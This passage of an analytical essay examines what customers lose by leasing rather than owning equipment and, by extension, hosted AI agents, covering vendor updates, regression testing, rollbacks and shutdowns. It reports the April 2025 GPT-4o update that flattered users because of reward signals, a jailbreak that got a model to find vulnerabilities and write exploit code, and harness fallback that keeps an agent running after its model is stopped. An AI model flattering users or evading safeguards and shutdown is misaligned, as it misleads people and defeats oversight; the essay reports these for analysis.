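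Ten years later the market had changed considerably. Wyzanski (1967) reported in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* that United's share fell from about 85% to 62% by 1963, and that the number of its machines on lease fell from 91,000 to 26,000. Shoe factories bought more than 53,000 of the machines they had been leasing. Many of United's machines reached a growing second-hand market, and new factories could start without leasing anything from the company. Yet about 90% of the machines United shipped in that decade were leased, because shoemakers wanted to avoid large purchases and be able to return expensive machines easily.

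The decree was not the only cause of United's decline. New methods such as injection moulding, in which United was weaker, were replacing the stitching and nailing that most of its machines did. The U.S. Supreme Court was not satisfied with the result, and in 1968 it told the lower court to impose stronger measures if the decree had not restored competition, adding that "a decade is enough". The following year United agreed to sell enough assets to reduce its share to a third of the market.

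Wiley and colleagues think the 1953 decision was wrong about leasing. Suppose customers would pay a monopolist 20 for the first year's use of a machine, and expect a rival to offer the same use for 10 in the second year. They will pay 30 either to lease the machine for two years or to buy it. Either way, they have no reason to switch when the rival appears, so the lease excludes the rival no more than a sale would.

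This is a good objection to the idea that long leases are harmful in themselves. It is a weaker answer to Wyzanski's point about unwritten policies, because customers who can plan for an expected rival still can't plan for a policy change they don't foresee. The article discusses clauses aimed at competitors separately, and notes that United charged departing customers less than the full rent they still owed. Even so, a charge that applies only to customers who leave for a rival discourages switching.

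Some parts of the remedy would transfer to agents more easily than others. Shorter commitments and equal exit terms work for any subscription, and cloud-switching laws have similar aims. A compulsory sale would be harder to apply, because buyers could copy an agent's weights.

### IBM

IBM had about 90% of the market for tabulating machines, which processed data on punched cards. It leased the machines and refused to sell them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 1996 *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination*, the government's original complaint alleged that IBM charged a single price for rental and repair. The complaint also alleged that IBM limited what customers could use the machines for and restricted alterations, attachments and experiments. If a customer experimented anyway and invented something, IBM claimed rights to the invention. By 1955 IBM was also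 leasing its computers and not selling them.

Customers' existing records helped IBM win the computer market. Companies had years of data on punched cards, which the IBM 650 computer, introduced in 1954, could read. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) cites figures that put IBM's share of the value of installed computers at 56.1% in 1955 and 75.3% in 1956. Its main competitor, Remington Rand, had far fewer punched-card customers to move to computers. An agent vendor can gain a similar advantage from the instructions, tool connections and work histories that customers build up around its product, particularly if a rival's agent cannot use them.

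IBM settled the case in 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties, which borrowed much from the United Shoe decree. IBM had to offer its machines for sale at prices reasonably related to the rent. It could no longer require customers to disclose what they did with their computers, and it lost most of its power to forbid alterations and experiments. It also had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repair companies and give them the technical documents its own repair staff used.

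Wiley and colleagues note that most customers went on renting. According to one newspaper account they cite, IBM itself turned towards sales in the 1970s because computers were improving so fast that it feared being left with obsolete rental machines. Rapid improvement can therefore make leasing a burden for the vendor. This also applies to hosted AI, where the vendor or its cloud partner is left with the ageing hardware, though outdated model weights cost little to keep.

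Some customers remained dependent on IBM even after they gained the right to buy its machines. In 1996 the government reviewed the decree and interviewed more than 100 users of IBM's mid-range and mainframe computers. It concluded that users of one mainframe family, System/390, still had programs they could not feasibly move to another system. It therefore kept the decree in force for those machines until July 2001, to give customers time to adjust their plans and negotiate protections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, their best leverage was the threat of buying their other computer products elsewhere.

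A company that owned its mainframe was still locked in to IBM by the software it had written for the machine. A business that builds its work around one agent will have the same difficulty switching, even if it pays by the month and can cancel at any time.

### Products that customers own

Manufacturers can also use software to control equipment they have sold. A farmer who buys a John Deere tractor owns it but may be unable to repair it. According to State AG Report's *FTC Secures Settlement with Deere & Company*, Deere makes the only software tools that can carry out electronic repairs on its machines, and it reserved them for authorised dealers. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, adds that owners and independent mechanics could not get the full version. A farmer with a broken machine might have to wait for a dealer and pay what the dealer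 asked.

The US Federal Trade Commission and five states sued Deere under antitrust law in January 2025. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. The two sides announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Deere agreed to pay the states $1 million and to give farmers and independent mechanics the repair tools that its dealers have. Ferguson (2026), the commission's chairman, gave the end of the year as the deadline. Deere had agreed in April to pay $99 million in a separate case brought by farmers.

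The obligation lasts ten years. Deere has to share a new tool only once more than half of its dealers have it, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). The National Agricultural Law Center noted that the settlement needed final court approval to take effect, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* lists the case as pending. If the court approves the settlement, farmers would get the tools to diagnose and repair their tractors, but Deere would still write the software.

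Remote control can also be used to disable farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of them travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely and would not start. Few people would object to locking stolen machines, but the same lock would also work against a farmer in a dispute with the company, and the farmer would have to rely on the contract or the courts for protection.

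A case in Poland involved locks that the customer did not know about. The regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie owned trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag and in 2022 sent several to an independent workshop, SPS, for major maintenance. SPS followed the manual, but the trains would not start afterwards. It hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted and examined the trains' software. They reported that some trains were programmed to lock up if they stood still for long enough, and that one version of the software contained the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. They also found an undocumented button sequence in the driver's cab that released a lock. Newag denied installing any locks, suggested that someone else had tampered with the software, and sued the workshop and the researchers.

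If the researchers are right, the manufacturer needed no remote connection because it had decided in advance when the trains would stop. SPS could discover this because it had the trains and their software in its workshop. A customer who suspected something similar in a hosted agent would have no copy of the software to examine. It could only compare the agent's behaviour under different conditions, such as with and without a rival's tool connected, and might not think to test the right one.

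A product that depends on its maker's servers can fail even when the maker and the owner have no dispute. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 robot designed to talk with children, and ran its conversations on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced that an investment had fallen through and that it was closing. Parents who had bought the robot would lose its main functions when the servers stopped. Embodied then released an update that let owners connect the robot to OpenMoxie, free software running on their own computers.

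The update gave Moxie's owners back part of what they had paid for, but it required some technical skill and an account with another AI company to generate the robot's speech. It also depended on Embodied's help while the company could still connect to the robots. A customer leasing an AI agent would need similar help if the vendor failed, and would be worse off than Moxie's owners if the vendor's creditors were unwilling to provide it.

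### When the vendor bears the cost of failure

The best argument for leasing is that it can make the vendor pay for its product's faults. Under many of its leases, United earned a fee for every pair of shoes that passed through a machine, so it earned little from a broken one. It employed 828 travelling mechanics in 1951, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts described their work as uniformly excellent, prompt and courteous. Wiley and colleagues point out that a mechanic paid for each repair gains by fixing a symptom and being called back. A lessor paid for output has a reason to fix the cause.

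They also argue that Wyzanski weakened this incentive when he ordered separate charges for repairs. A shoemaker who paid the whole cost of good maintenance but shared its benefit with United might buy too little of it. But free repairs had made careful factories pay for careless ones, because everyone paid the same rates while factories with inexperienced managers or poor labour relations needed far more visits.

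Aircraft engines provide better evidence, because the same manufacturer has offered them under different contracts. Since the 1960s some operators have paid the manufacturer a fixed amount per flight hour to maintain their engines. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine, 2012) compared Rolls-Royce engines under these performance-based contracts with engines whose owners paid for the labour and materials used in each repair. Reliability was 25% to 40% higher under the performance-based contracts, after adjusting for the fact that customers had not chosen their contracts at random. The paper attributed the difference to more frequent scheduled maintenance and more careful work each time.

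These contracts still leave the customer with some risk. When parts of Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000 engine began to wear out early, the company expected the problem to cost it about £2.4 billion by 2023, but airlines still had to ground aircraft and rearrange flights. The manufacturer also could not afford to promise a fixed price without data from the engine and a say in its maintenance, so the service the airline pays for includes the manufacturer's control over the engine.

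The same reasoning supports giving an agent's vendor the power to repair it remotely, provided that the vendor loses money when the agent fails. Many agent contracts do not meet that condition. If the wholesaler pays for each employee who uses the agent, a failed task costs the vendor almost nothing. If it pays by the amount of text the model processes, the vendor may earn more when the agent makes a mistake and has to start again. Customers may still leave after too many failures, but lock-in of the kind IBM's customers experienced weakens that threat over time.

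A price per correctly paid invoice would be closer to United's fee per pair of shoes. Some vendors of customer-service agents already charge per resolved case. An airline and an engine manufacturer can easily agree on how long an aircraft flew, but correct payments are harder to measure because an error can go unnoticed for weeks until a supplier complains. A vendor paid by the invoice would also earn more if its next update made the agent query fewer doubtful ones. The wholesaler would need to check a sample of invoices itself and have a contract that let it withhold the fee for any that were paid incorrectly.

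## Changing an agent by remote update, and changing it back

When the wholesaler checks invoices to settle its bill, it can also notice that the agent has changed. A vendor may announce a new version, adjust an agent's instructions or filters without notice, or accidentally break something in a model it meant to leave alone. The customer can prepare only for announced changes and has to discover the others from the agent's behaviour. In several recent cases, the vendor itself learned of the problem from customers' complaints.

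### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle, and the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

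The flattery came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several scoring signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company's engineers tested it alone.

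OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the test results and the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI reversed the update in two steps. Late on Sunday it rewrote the model's standing instructions, a quick change that reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. A ChatGPT user who disliked the new version on Friday could give it different instructions or choose another model, but could not bring back the old GPT-4o. A similar update to an agent could do more than irritate people. A flattering invoice agent might approve a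 disputed payment because the clerk who asked about it seemed to want it paid.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It announced the change in a message inside the product and let users switch back, which gave them real control, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, after 34 days of complaints.

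On 26 March, Anthropic accidentally introduced a bug into Claude Code, which normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it took each earlier step. To save money, Anthropic had written code to clear the older reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code cleared it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of the record of why it had acted, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have stored. It fixed the bug on 10 April and later reset every subscriber's usage limits.

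The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where Anthropic's staff might have seen it. Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when it was later given the faulty code and the related files, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Its account describes a notice to users about the thinking setting, but no similar notice about this instruction.

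These changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents. They did not affect the API, so customers that called the same model directly from their own harness kept the behaviour they had. Customers that leased the harness got the changed behaviour even if they had pinned the model version.

### Faults in serving a model

Anthropic has also had faults of a different kind, in the systems that deliver a model's answers. It runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and intends customers to get the same quality from each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another corrupted the output of several models on Google's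 chips, and the third came from an error in a compiler, the program that translates code for a chip.

The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server during the period.

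Agents are particularly exposed to such faults because they call the model many times per task. If a fault affects 0.8% of calls at random, an agent that makes 20 calls per task encounters it in about 15% of tasks (1 − 0.992²⁰). The actual routing bug was less evenly spread, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. It therefore affected fewer people, some of them repeatedly.

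Even Anthropic needed weeks to establish what had changed. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on 9 September that the company had resolved two bugs and was still investigating complaints about its top model, Opus 4.1. Three days later the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, and on 17 September it published an explanation covering three bugs. By then it had established that users of Opus 4.1 had received corrupted output from 25 to 28 August. A customer that had used Opus 4.1 to do its accounts that week would have learned only in mid-September that it should check them again.

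Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Nothing in these cases contradicts that, but customers cannot verify it, because a deliberate cut in quality can look the same to them as an accidental fault.

| Change | Layer | In effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Weights | 24 to 29 April 2025 | New instructions, then the previous version |
| Misrouted requests | Vendor's servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Corrected routing |
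| Less thinking by default | Harness setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Previous default |
| Lost reasoning | Harness | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Corrected code |
| Word limits | Vendor's instructions | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Instruction withdrawn |

Anthropic could restore a default or delete a sentence almost at once. Most of the delay came before that, because it first had to find the cause or accept that users were right.

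### How a customer can detect a change

Suppose the wholesaler keeps a set of old invoices for which it knows the correct result. It runs them through the agent before and after an update and compares the pass rates. The number of invoices it needs for each version is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²,

where a and b are the two pass rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test catches a real change of this size four times out of five.

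For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.468 + 0.84 × 0.466)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 685 invoices per version. A fall from 90% to 70% takes only about 62 to detect, while a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770. Smaller changes require many more invoices because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the pass rates. This helps explain how Anthropic could test its word limits for weeks without detecting a problem.

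The formula assumes different invoices for each version. If the wholesaler tests both versions on the same invoices and compares the results one by one, it may need far fewer. For example, if an update breaks 7% of the tasks and fixes 2%, the pass rate again falls by five points, but about 280 invoices would be enough. The reduction is smaller if the agent often gives different answers to the same invoice. A wholesaler that tests every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before it calls the vendor.

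An overall pass rate can also hide a serious decline on one type of task. For example, an agent might handle equal numbers of routine invoices, foreign invoices and credit notes, with a 90% pass rate on each. If an update raises the rate to 99% on routine invoices, leaves it at 90% on foreign invoices and lowers it to 81% on credit notes, the overall rate is still 90%.

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Canadian bank BMO guards against this. One of its agents audits the tax forms and income documents that people submit with mortgage applications. The bank updates the agent's written procedures but does not change the model. A revised procedure can go live only if it roughly matches the earlier pass rate in every category, including cases that the bank's policy does not explicitly cover. Each approved change leaves a readable record of the words that changed, so the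 bank can see what it would restore by undoing it.

The bank's test set had 210 cases, 70 in each of three categories. By the calculation above, a test of 70 cases will usually detect a fall from 90% to 70% but miss a fall to 85%. The bank runs each case several times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's answers but does not make up for having few different documents.

The customer's choice of which earlier version to compare against also matters. If each update may lose 5% of its predecessor's pass rate, ten updates can take an agent from 90% to 54% without failing any comparison. Shu and colleagues therefore measure every candidate in a round of revisions against the version that began the round. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar rule for agents that rewrite their own instructions.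 An update must improve on the current version in some respect and must not fall too far below a fixed reference version in any ability the operator wants to protect. Lonkar also requires fresh test tasks that were not used to create the update. The proposal is mathematical, and Lonkar did not try it on a real agent, but the wholesaler could meet the requirement for fresh tasks by not showing the vendor its test invoices.

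Customers can also learn from records of ordinary work. In 2026 the software engineer Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found the agent had moved from studying code before changing it to editing it immediately. Anthropic's explanation did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. Such an audit can reveal a change in how an agent works before the pass rate falls. The wholesaler might notice that the agent has stopped opening delivery records for some suppliers, even though every payment so far has been correct. It can do this only if the vendor supplies detailed logs.

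In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed tests for whether two services are running the same model. They sent the same prompts to both, collected several answers to each and measured whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, their best test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights.

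Later work made monitoring cheaper and clarified its limits. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) requested a single fragment of a word and the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives. Tracking these probabilities over time allowed them to detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Some vendors do not disclose the probabilities, however, so the method cannot be used on their models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that tests relying on text alone are poor at detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed copy of the same model. All these tests can detect a difference, but they cannot show whether it is for the worse.

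They also do not show which part of the agent changed. To find out, the customer can send the same tasks directly to the model and through the leased harness. In April 2026 this comparison would have pointed to Claude Code, because the model behind the API was working normally. In August 2025 both routes could have shown the fault.

### How a rollback works

Once somebody has found a harmful change, returning the agent to its earlier state takes several steps:

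1. The vendor identifies the layer that changed. Restoring old weights does nothing about a bad instruction.
2. The customer pauses the agent or removes its permission to act, so that the fault does no more damage during the repair.
3. The vendor loads the old version onto enough servers and moves requests to it, usually in stages.
4. The vendor restores the instructions, harness and tool descriptions that worked with that version.
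5. The customer checks the agent's stored memory and any tasks it left half finished.
6. The customer compares the agent's log with outside records, such as bank statements, and corrects the errors.
7. The customer repeats its tests and gives the agent its permissions back.

The customer can do the last three steps well and still fail if the vendor can't or won't do its part. At a minimum, the vendor must have kept the old version, and with a hosted agent the vendor decides whether to keep it.

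On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users who had built their work around the old model or grown attached to its warmth protested loudly, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get it back. OpenAI could restore the menu entry in days because it had kept the weights and was still serving the model to businesses through its API. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

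On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In a service of that size, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. They had kept the model for six more months by complaining together in public, which is how customers can influence a vendor when they have no right to keep a model.

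The old version may also be unsafe. Many updates close security holes, and an agent that returns to last month's harness may again follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The vendor may know about the danger but be unable to explain it without helping attackers. It can sometimes restore an old model with a new safeguard, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Claude Fable 5 before the model returned, but the customer then gets a slightly different product. Rules for cars allow for this problem. If an update fails, the car can be put into a safe state instead of being restored to its previous software.

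### What remains after a rollback

Even when the old version of an agent is safe, the agent's memory can make it work badly. Suppose an update lets the invoice agent store a supplier's payment terms as a table instead of a sentence. After a rollback, the old version may be unable to read the table, or may read a discount as a surcharge. A mistaken memory that the old version can read is worse. If the faulty version noted that a supplier's duplicate invoices are acceptable, the restored version will follow the note. To prevent this, the wholesaler would need to restore a copy of the memory from before the update, and would lose everything correct that the agent had learned since.

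Rollback also leaves the agent's past actions in place, since it "restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions", as Lonkar writes. If the faulty version paid 12 duplicate invoices of €3,000 each before the wholesaler noticed, the suppliers still have the €36,000 after the rollback. The wholesaler must ask for the money back, and a supplier in financial trouble may not return it. If the agent emailed a supplier to say its contract was over, the wholesaler must send a second email, which may not repair the relationship.

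Restoring an agent's memory can cause duplicate payments. If the wholesaler restores Monday's copy on Thursday, the agent no longer has a record of the payments it made on Tuesday and Wednesday and may make them again. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank refuse any number it has already seen. This works because the record of payments is kept outside the agent, so the rollback does not erase it.

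A faulty update to security software in July 2024 showed how much damage can outlast a quick withdrawal. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from deep inside the operating system. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a new file of detection rules that made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines.

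Computers that connected after the withdrawal were safe. Many that had already crashed crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand and often after finding a separate key for the encrypted disk. It took about ten days to get 99% of the affected software running again. Meanwhile, hospitals cancelled appointments and airlines cancelled flights.

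Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on the Falcon program. This did not protect them, because that choice did not apply to detection-rule files, much as pinning a model version does not pin an agent's harness. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all customers at once. Afterwards it began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

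The vendor can usually repair a hosted agent remotely, because the agent does not have to restart on the customer's premises. But if an update leads a coding agent to delete files or change settings on a customer's servers, withdrawing the update does not restore the files or settings. A leased robot's actions can also have effects that outlast the update, and a bad update can break the connection through which the vendor would send the correction.

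### Releasing updates in stages

Because a rollback can fail in many ways, it is better to catch a bad update before it goes live. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-stage process for robots whose skills come as replaceable software modules. The system registers a new version without activating it, then checks whether the rest of the software can still call it, whether existing safety rules cover everything it can do, whether it behaves too differently from the old version, and whether the system could still recover if the new version failed.

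A version that passes goes to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it attempts standard tasks and faces disturbances such as delays and missing tools. It then goes through a shadow run, in which it receives the same live inputs as the old version and proposes actions, but only the old version acts. If the results are good enough, the system activates the new version, monitors it, and restores the old one if performance drifts.

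Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated robot arm that had to grasp, align and place objects. They prepared 42 updates and deliberately put faults in 24 of them. The initial checks blocked 18 of the faulty updates and none of the harmless ones. Of the problems that testing found before activation, 40% appeared only in the shadow run.

In a larger comparison over six rounds of updates, a system that installed every new version ended with a task success rate of 72.9%, but 60% of its activations in the final round were unsafe. The staged process had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. A robot that never received an update reached 65.5%.

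The paper concludes that staging preserves most of the benefit of updating. These averages suggest it preserves about a quarter, 1.9 points out of 7.4, but results varied so much between runs that the true share is uncertain. For another experiment, the paper reports a "false accept" rate of 54% to 64%, yet also reports that the process caught every faulty update. It attributes the rate to stricter settings rejecting more candidates, including some harmless ones. If so, "false accept" is the wrong label, and the process may have rejected more than half of the good updates.

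The researchers also estimated what happens when the process lacks one of its stages:

| Process | Faulty updates caught | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 75.0% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 67.7% |
| No shadow run | 66.7% | 6.2% | 74.1% | 67.2% |
| No recovery check | 70.8% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 67.5% |
| No monitoring after activation | 62.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% | 66.8% |
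| No rollback | 75.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 66.2% |
| No sandbox | 58.3% | 12.5% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Initial interface and policy checks only | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 65.8% |
| No process at all | 0.0% | 40.0% | – | 72.9% |

Qin and colleagues measured only the top and bottom rows in full. They calculated the rest from recordings of the complete process by working out which updates would have got through without a given stage. When they ran two of these versions on a smaller scale, the results were within two points of the calculated ones. The calculation cannot account for how a missing stage would have changed the robot's later behaviour.

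Task success hardly changes across the first seven rows of the table, while unsafe activations rise from none to one in six. A customer that monitors only task success could therefore miss the difference. Checking before activation that recovery would work raised successful rollbacks from 58.3% to 79.6%. Even with every stage in place, one rollback in five failed, in a simulation where the old version was always available and no payments had been made.

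The wholesaler could run a simple version of this process when its vendor retires a pinned model. Both versions are available during the notice period, so the new one can read each day's invoices with its bank connection switched off while the old one pays them. At 60 invoices per working day, the wholesaler would pass 685 comparisons on the twelfth working day. It would pay for two agents during the test. It cannot test the vendor's overnight changes to the harness this way unless the vendor agrees to offer the old and new harnesses side by side.

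## Who can shut a leased agent down

The wholesaler can test a replacement only if its vendor gives notice, and a shutdown may come without notice. A shutdown can stop one task, cut off one customer, or withdraw the model from everyone. A party that can do either of the first two often cannot do the third.

### Three levels of shutdown

Customers can usually stop a task with a button or a command. The vendor can also stop it, for example through a safety filter. So can anyone who runs a tool the agent needs, such as the wholesaler's bank.

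A vendor can stop all of a customer's agents at once by suspending the customer's account, perhaps over an unpaid bill or a suspected breach of the terms. A reseller or cloud company between the two can do the same, and the model's maker can cut off the reseller. If OpenAI suspended HubSpot's account, the businesses that use HubSpot's Breeze agents would lose them, even if OpenAI had no complaint against those businesses. Customers can also cut off their own access by cancelling the keys their software uses to reach the model.

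Withdrawing a hosted model from everyone requires control of all the servers that run it. The maker and its cloud partners normally control those servers between them, and the wholesaler has no say in the decision. Nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model.

A government normally has no switch of its own at any level, but it can order a company to use one.

### What keeps running after the model stops

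Stopping the model prevents further decisions, but software that already has its instructions from the agent carries on.

Suppose the invoice agent sends the bank a file of 30 payments on Thursday, dated for Friday, and the vendor withdraws the model that evening. The bank still makes the payments, because the instructions are valid and the bank does not know that the agent has stopped. A coding agent may have started a program that copies a database, or scheduled a nightly job, and these continue until somebody stops them. An interrupted job can also be worse than one that never began. If the agent was moving customer records between two systems, some records may now be in both and others in neither.

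The agent may even keep running on a different model, because a harness can send its requests elsewhere when the first model doesn't respond. This is useful during an outage, but it defeats an attempt to stop the agent by shutting off its model.

Stopping an agent also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new controls on frontier work, including a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, a thousand agents that each act every five seconds could take 7,000 more actions. The delay before anyone gives the order will often be much longer than 35 seconds.

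To stop an agent completely, the customer has to act on its own systems. It should first cancel the agent's credentials so that the agent cannot start anything new. Then it has to stop the programs and scheduled jobs the agent created, and withdraw any instructions that banks or suppliers have not yet carried out. The vendor cannot do most of this because it has no access to those systems. The work is easier if the agent had its own account instead of using an employee's, because the customer can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

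### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night no customer could use either. The two share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

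Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government responded to the report with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

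The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

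| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Fable: general users. Mythos: selected partners |
| 12 June | Export-control order | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial approval | Mythos: a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Return | Fable: general users, first on Anthropic's own services. Mythos: approved organisations |

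The government gave national security as its reason. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models for uses the safeguards should prevent. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that officials were worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Bove also cited a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted.

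Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The order gave no details of the danger, and at that point the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no vendor can prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It did support letting the government block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

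Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could repeat the test.

The government still had some reason for caution. Three days after a launch, officials who see one jailbreak cannot know whether it is an isolated fault or the first of many, and a pause gives them time to find out. That would justify a short suspension better than one of nearly three weeks. Using export law is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a jailbreak works equally well for American users.

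The controls ended with an agreement. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms cover much more than the jailbreak in Amazon's report.

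### What customers lost

Customers lost both models on a Friday evening without notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, pointed out that the shutdown could interrupt a company's service even if its American staff posed no problem under the order. It advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and coding systems that called either model, including those that selected a model automatically.

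The damage was probably limited, because Fable had been available for only three days and most customers could return to the model they had used the week before. Companies whose software always adopted the newest model were more exposed, since some may not have known they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig warned that before switching to a substitute, a company might have to check it against internal policies, promises to customers and industry rules. Many more businesses would have faced that work at once if the government had withdrawn a model they had used for a year.

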